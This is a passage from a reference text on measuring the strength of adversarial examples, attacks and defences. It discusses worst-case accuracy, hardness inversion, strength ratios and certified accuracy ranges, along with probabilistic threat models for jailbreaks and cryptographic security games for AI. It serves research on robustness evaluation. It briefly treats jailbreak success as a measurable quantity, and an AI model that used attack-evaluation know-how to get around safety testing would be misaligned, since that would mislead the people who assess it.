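The way a tester combines results can also change the conclusion. If papers compare two defences using different attacks, each defence may look better against one of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging:

Accuracy = mean over images of (minimum over attacks of whether the model is correct)

Here a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With language models, the tester also has to say whether one success in many tries is enough.

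Any figure for strength needs a margin of error that covers the choice of inputs, randomness in the attack or model, and mistakes by a judge.

The date of a test matters because the test covers only the attacks someone has tried. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists, but in practice counts an image as robust if a set of strong attacks fails on it. If a later attack lowers the robust accuracy, Carlini and colleagues want later papers to use the lower figure, because the original result was wrong.

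### Two logical demands

A sound definition must not count an attack as weaker when the attacker gains options, since the attacker can ignore them. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence looks more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, such as one who can succeed with any wrong class rather than only a particular one. They treat such results as a sign that the test was incomplete.

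A badly chosen score can cause the same problem even if every search is perfect. Like adversarial severity, the mean perturbation over successful attacks rises when a new method succeeds on an image that needs a large change, which makes the attack look weaker. Counting each failure as an infinite distance and taking the median avoids this.

The version of APGD that did badly in AttackBench doesn't violate the demand, because it had to use five starting points every time. An attacker free to choose the number would have used one.

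Second, rescaling the logits must not change the rating of a given set of altered images. But if rescaling makes an attack find worse images, the attack has a real weakness that a sound measure should record.

### One definition for each object

The three definitions below combine the requirements above with measures that researchers already use. The combinations are this reference's own and are not established standards.

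For an adversarial example x′ made from an input x:

Strength of x′ = (smallest perturbation known for x) / (perturbation in x′)

The score divides the size of the smallest known perturbation that works by the size of the one being scored. Both sizes must use the same norm, target models and rule for success. The score is at most 1, and a score of 1 means that nobody knows of a smaller perturbation that works. On the four-pixel image, the smallest ℓ∞ change that works is 0.125, so the FGSM example with ε = 0.15 scores 0.83 and the one with ε = 0.3 scores 0.42. A score can fall if someone later finds a smaller perturbation, so it must be reported with the date it was calculated.

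An attacker may care more about transfer than about making a small change to one model's input, in which case success can require fooling several models. For the two four-pixel classifiers from the earlier transfer example, the smallest ℓ2 change that brings the image to both boundaries has size 0.272. The attacker who followed only the first classifier's gradient needed a change of 0.471 to reach the second boundary, so that example scores 0.272/0.471 ≈ 0.58 on the pair.

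This score shows how close an example comes to the best one known for its image, but it doesn't measure how fragile the image is. Even a perturbation that everyone can see scores 1 if nobody has found a smaller one, so a report should also give the perturbation's absolute size.

For attacks A and B on the same inputs and targets:

A is at least as strong as B if S_A(ε, t) ≥ S_B(ε, t) for every permitted budget ε and cost t

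For an attack, S(ε, t) is the expected share of inputs on which it achieves a valid success with a perturbation of at most ε and effort of at most t. Effort can be measured in passes through the model, queries or time, and should include any search for good settings. Attack A is strictly stronger than attack B if its S is at least as high for every combination of ε and t, and higher for at least one.

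For a defence, strength is accuracy under the worst permitted attack:

R = share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and no permitted attack can break

Since R is usually unknown, the tester reports the range from the certified accuracy to the accuracy under the worst attack tried on each input. A network with no certificates and 75% accuracy under attack has a range from 0% to 75%, because the test has not ruled out an attack that breaks every image. The tester can still use the upper ends to rank models provisionally if the same strong attacks were used on every model and adapted to each.

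### How the common measures compare

None of the four usual measures meets all the requirements:

| Requirement | Confidence | Perturbation size | Transfer rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing rated | An example | An example, or an attack if averaged | An attack | An attack at one budget |
| Includes the size of the change | No | Yes | Only if the budget is stated | Only if the budget is stated |
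| Unaffected by rescaling the logits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra options cannot lower it | Not if averaged over successes | Not if averaged over successes | No | Yes, if the tester keeps the best result for each input |

The transfer rate fails the last requirement because the attacker can't see which option works best on the target, so extra steps can make an attack transfer less well, as with I-FGSM.

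None of these measures includes the validity check, the compute used, the margin of error or the date, so a paper has to report them separately. The success rate needs the fewest changes, because it is the function S in the definition for attacks when measured at every budget and amount of compute. Confidence is still useful when a system rejects uncertain answers, but the natural measure in that case is whether the system accepts the altered input.

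### What formal definitions add

The definitions of risk and robustness from 2018 make the success condition explicit but leave out cost. Chouldechova and colleagues go further for jailbreaks and combine the three choices behind a success probability in what they call a probabilistic threat model:

M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the success criterion, D the distribution of requests and C the attacker's conditions. Together with a rule for combining tries, these cover most of what is needed to compare two methods. But they define the success probability of a particular method, so a claim about a defence still needs a worst case over methods.

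Cryptographic definitions include that worst case. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early designers treated an algorithm as secure until someone found an attack. Formal definitions and proofs later replaced this practice. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes the standard form of such a definition, a security game, which has a setup, a condition for winning and a limit on the attacker's chance of winning. For example, if the attacker must guess which of two messages was encrypted, the chance must be no more than negligibly above one half.

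Villa and colleagues adapt this to AI systems. The game lists the attacker's powers, such as seeing the model, querying it or tampering with its training data. The attacker wins by getting a result that violates a stated condition, but trivial wins don't count. An attacker who trains a model to state that elephants can fly, for example, can't win by asking it whether they can. The attacker's advantage is

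Advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − p)

where p is the guaranteed chance of an acceptable result without an attack. If p is 0.9 and an attacker wins 40% of the time, the advantage is 0.3. The system is secure at level ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε, which here is a probability and not a perturbation budget.

This definition states the attacker's powers and rules out trivial successes, which many machine-learning papers fail to do. It is harder to apply, partly because, as Villa and colleagues accept, nobody can write an algorithm to decide whether a general-purpose system's answer is correct or useful. Cryptographers support claims about all efficient attackers by showing that a successful attack would solve a well-studied hard problem, but ordinary neural networks have no such proof. "Efficient" usually refers to how running time grows with the size of the problem, so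 it sets no definite time limit for attacking one network at one image size.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) sets explicit limits on the computing resources of both attacker and defender. It defines a transferable attack as one that produces inputs that every defender within a given compute limit mostly answers incorrectly and can't distinguish from natural inputs. An adversarial defence is a published model that withstands every attacker within a given compute limit, either by answering correctly or by flagging the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

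There may be neither an attack that beats every defence nor a defence that stops every attack. For example, if there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence stops only one attack, a different one in each case, then no attack beats both defences and no defence stops both attacks. Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task nevertheless has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence if the successful side has roughly the square of its opponents' resources. The guarantees can be modest. One version guarantees either an attack that causes errors on about 21% of inputs or a defence that may get up to 54% of an attacker's inputs wrong without flagging them differently from ordinary inputs.

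They also give "strictly stronger" a formal meaning for types of defence. On some specially constructed tasks with many valid answers, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can succeed where no fixed model with the same training budget can. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. These results concern what is possible for a task, so a tester can't use them to decide which of two existing networks is stronger.

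### Is a universal definition necessary?

Carlini and colleagues write that "there is no universally strongest attack", because each attack makes assumptions about the model. When testing a defence, they want testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack. On this view, ranking attacks is a distraction, and the tester should try many different ones, adapt them and keep the worst result for each image. None of the 576 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues tested did best at every budget, which supports the claim that no attack is universally strongest.

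This is the right approach to testing a defence, and it makes a universal ranking of attacks unnecessary for that purpose. It still requires definitions, because the worst case depends on which changes the threat model permits and which successes are valid. Someone who has to attack every image in every round of training also needs to know which attack works best with a given amount of computation, and considering an unlimited attacker doesn't help with that choice.

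Another objection is that the ordering proposed for attacks leaves many pairs unranked. In the four-image example, attack A does better at a budget of 1 and attack B at a budget of 6, so neither is at least as strong as the other. With real data, two attacks can go unranked because their order reverses slightly at a single budget. Ignoring small differences would rank more pairs, but could produce inconsistent results. For example, a tester might ignore gaps of up to one point. An attack that trails a second by one point would then count as at least as strong as the second, and the second could count as at least as strong as a third in the same way. But the first would trail the third by two points, so it would not count as at least as strong as the third.

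I think it is better to leave a pair unranked when the choice depends on the budget or the resources required. A reader with a definite threat model can often choose by looking only at the relevant part of the curves. A single average score always gives a ranking, but only by weighting the budgets, and the weights should reflect an actual attacker's needs.

A claim about a defence that meets the requirements could read as follows, with invented figures:

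> As of 1 December 2026, version 2 of network N keeps between 48% and 62% accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images against an attacker who has full access to the network, wants any wrong label and may change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Each end of that range has a sampling error of about three points. The lower figure comes from certificates, and the upper from the worst result for each image under AutoAttack and two adaptive attacks, with up to 20,000 passes per image in total. Accuracy without an attack is 80%. People checked 100 successful adversarial examples and still saw the original class in 98 of them.
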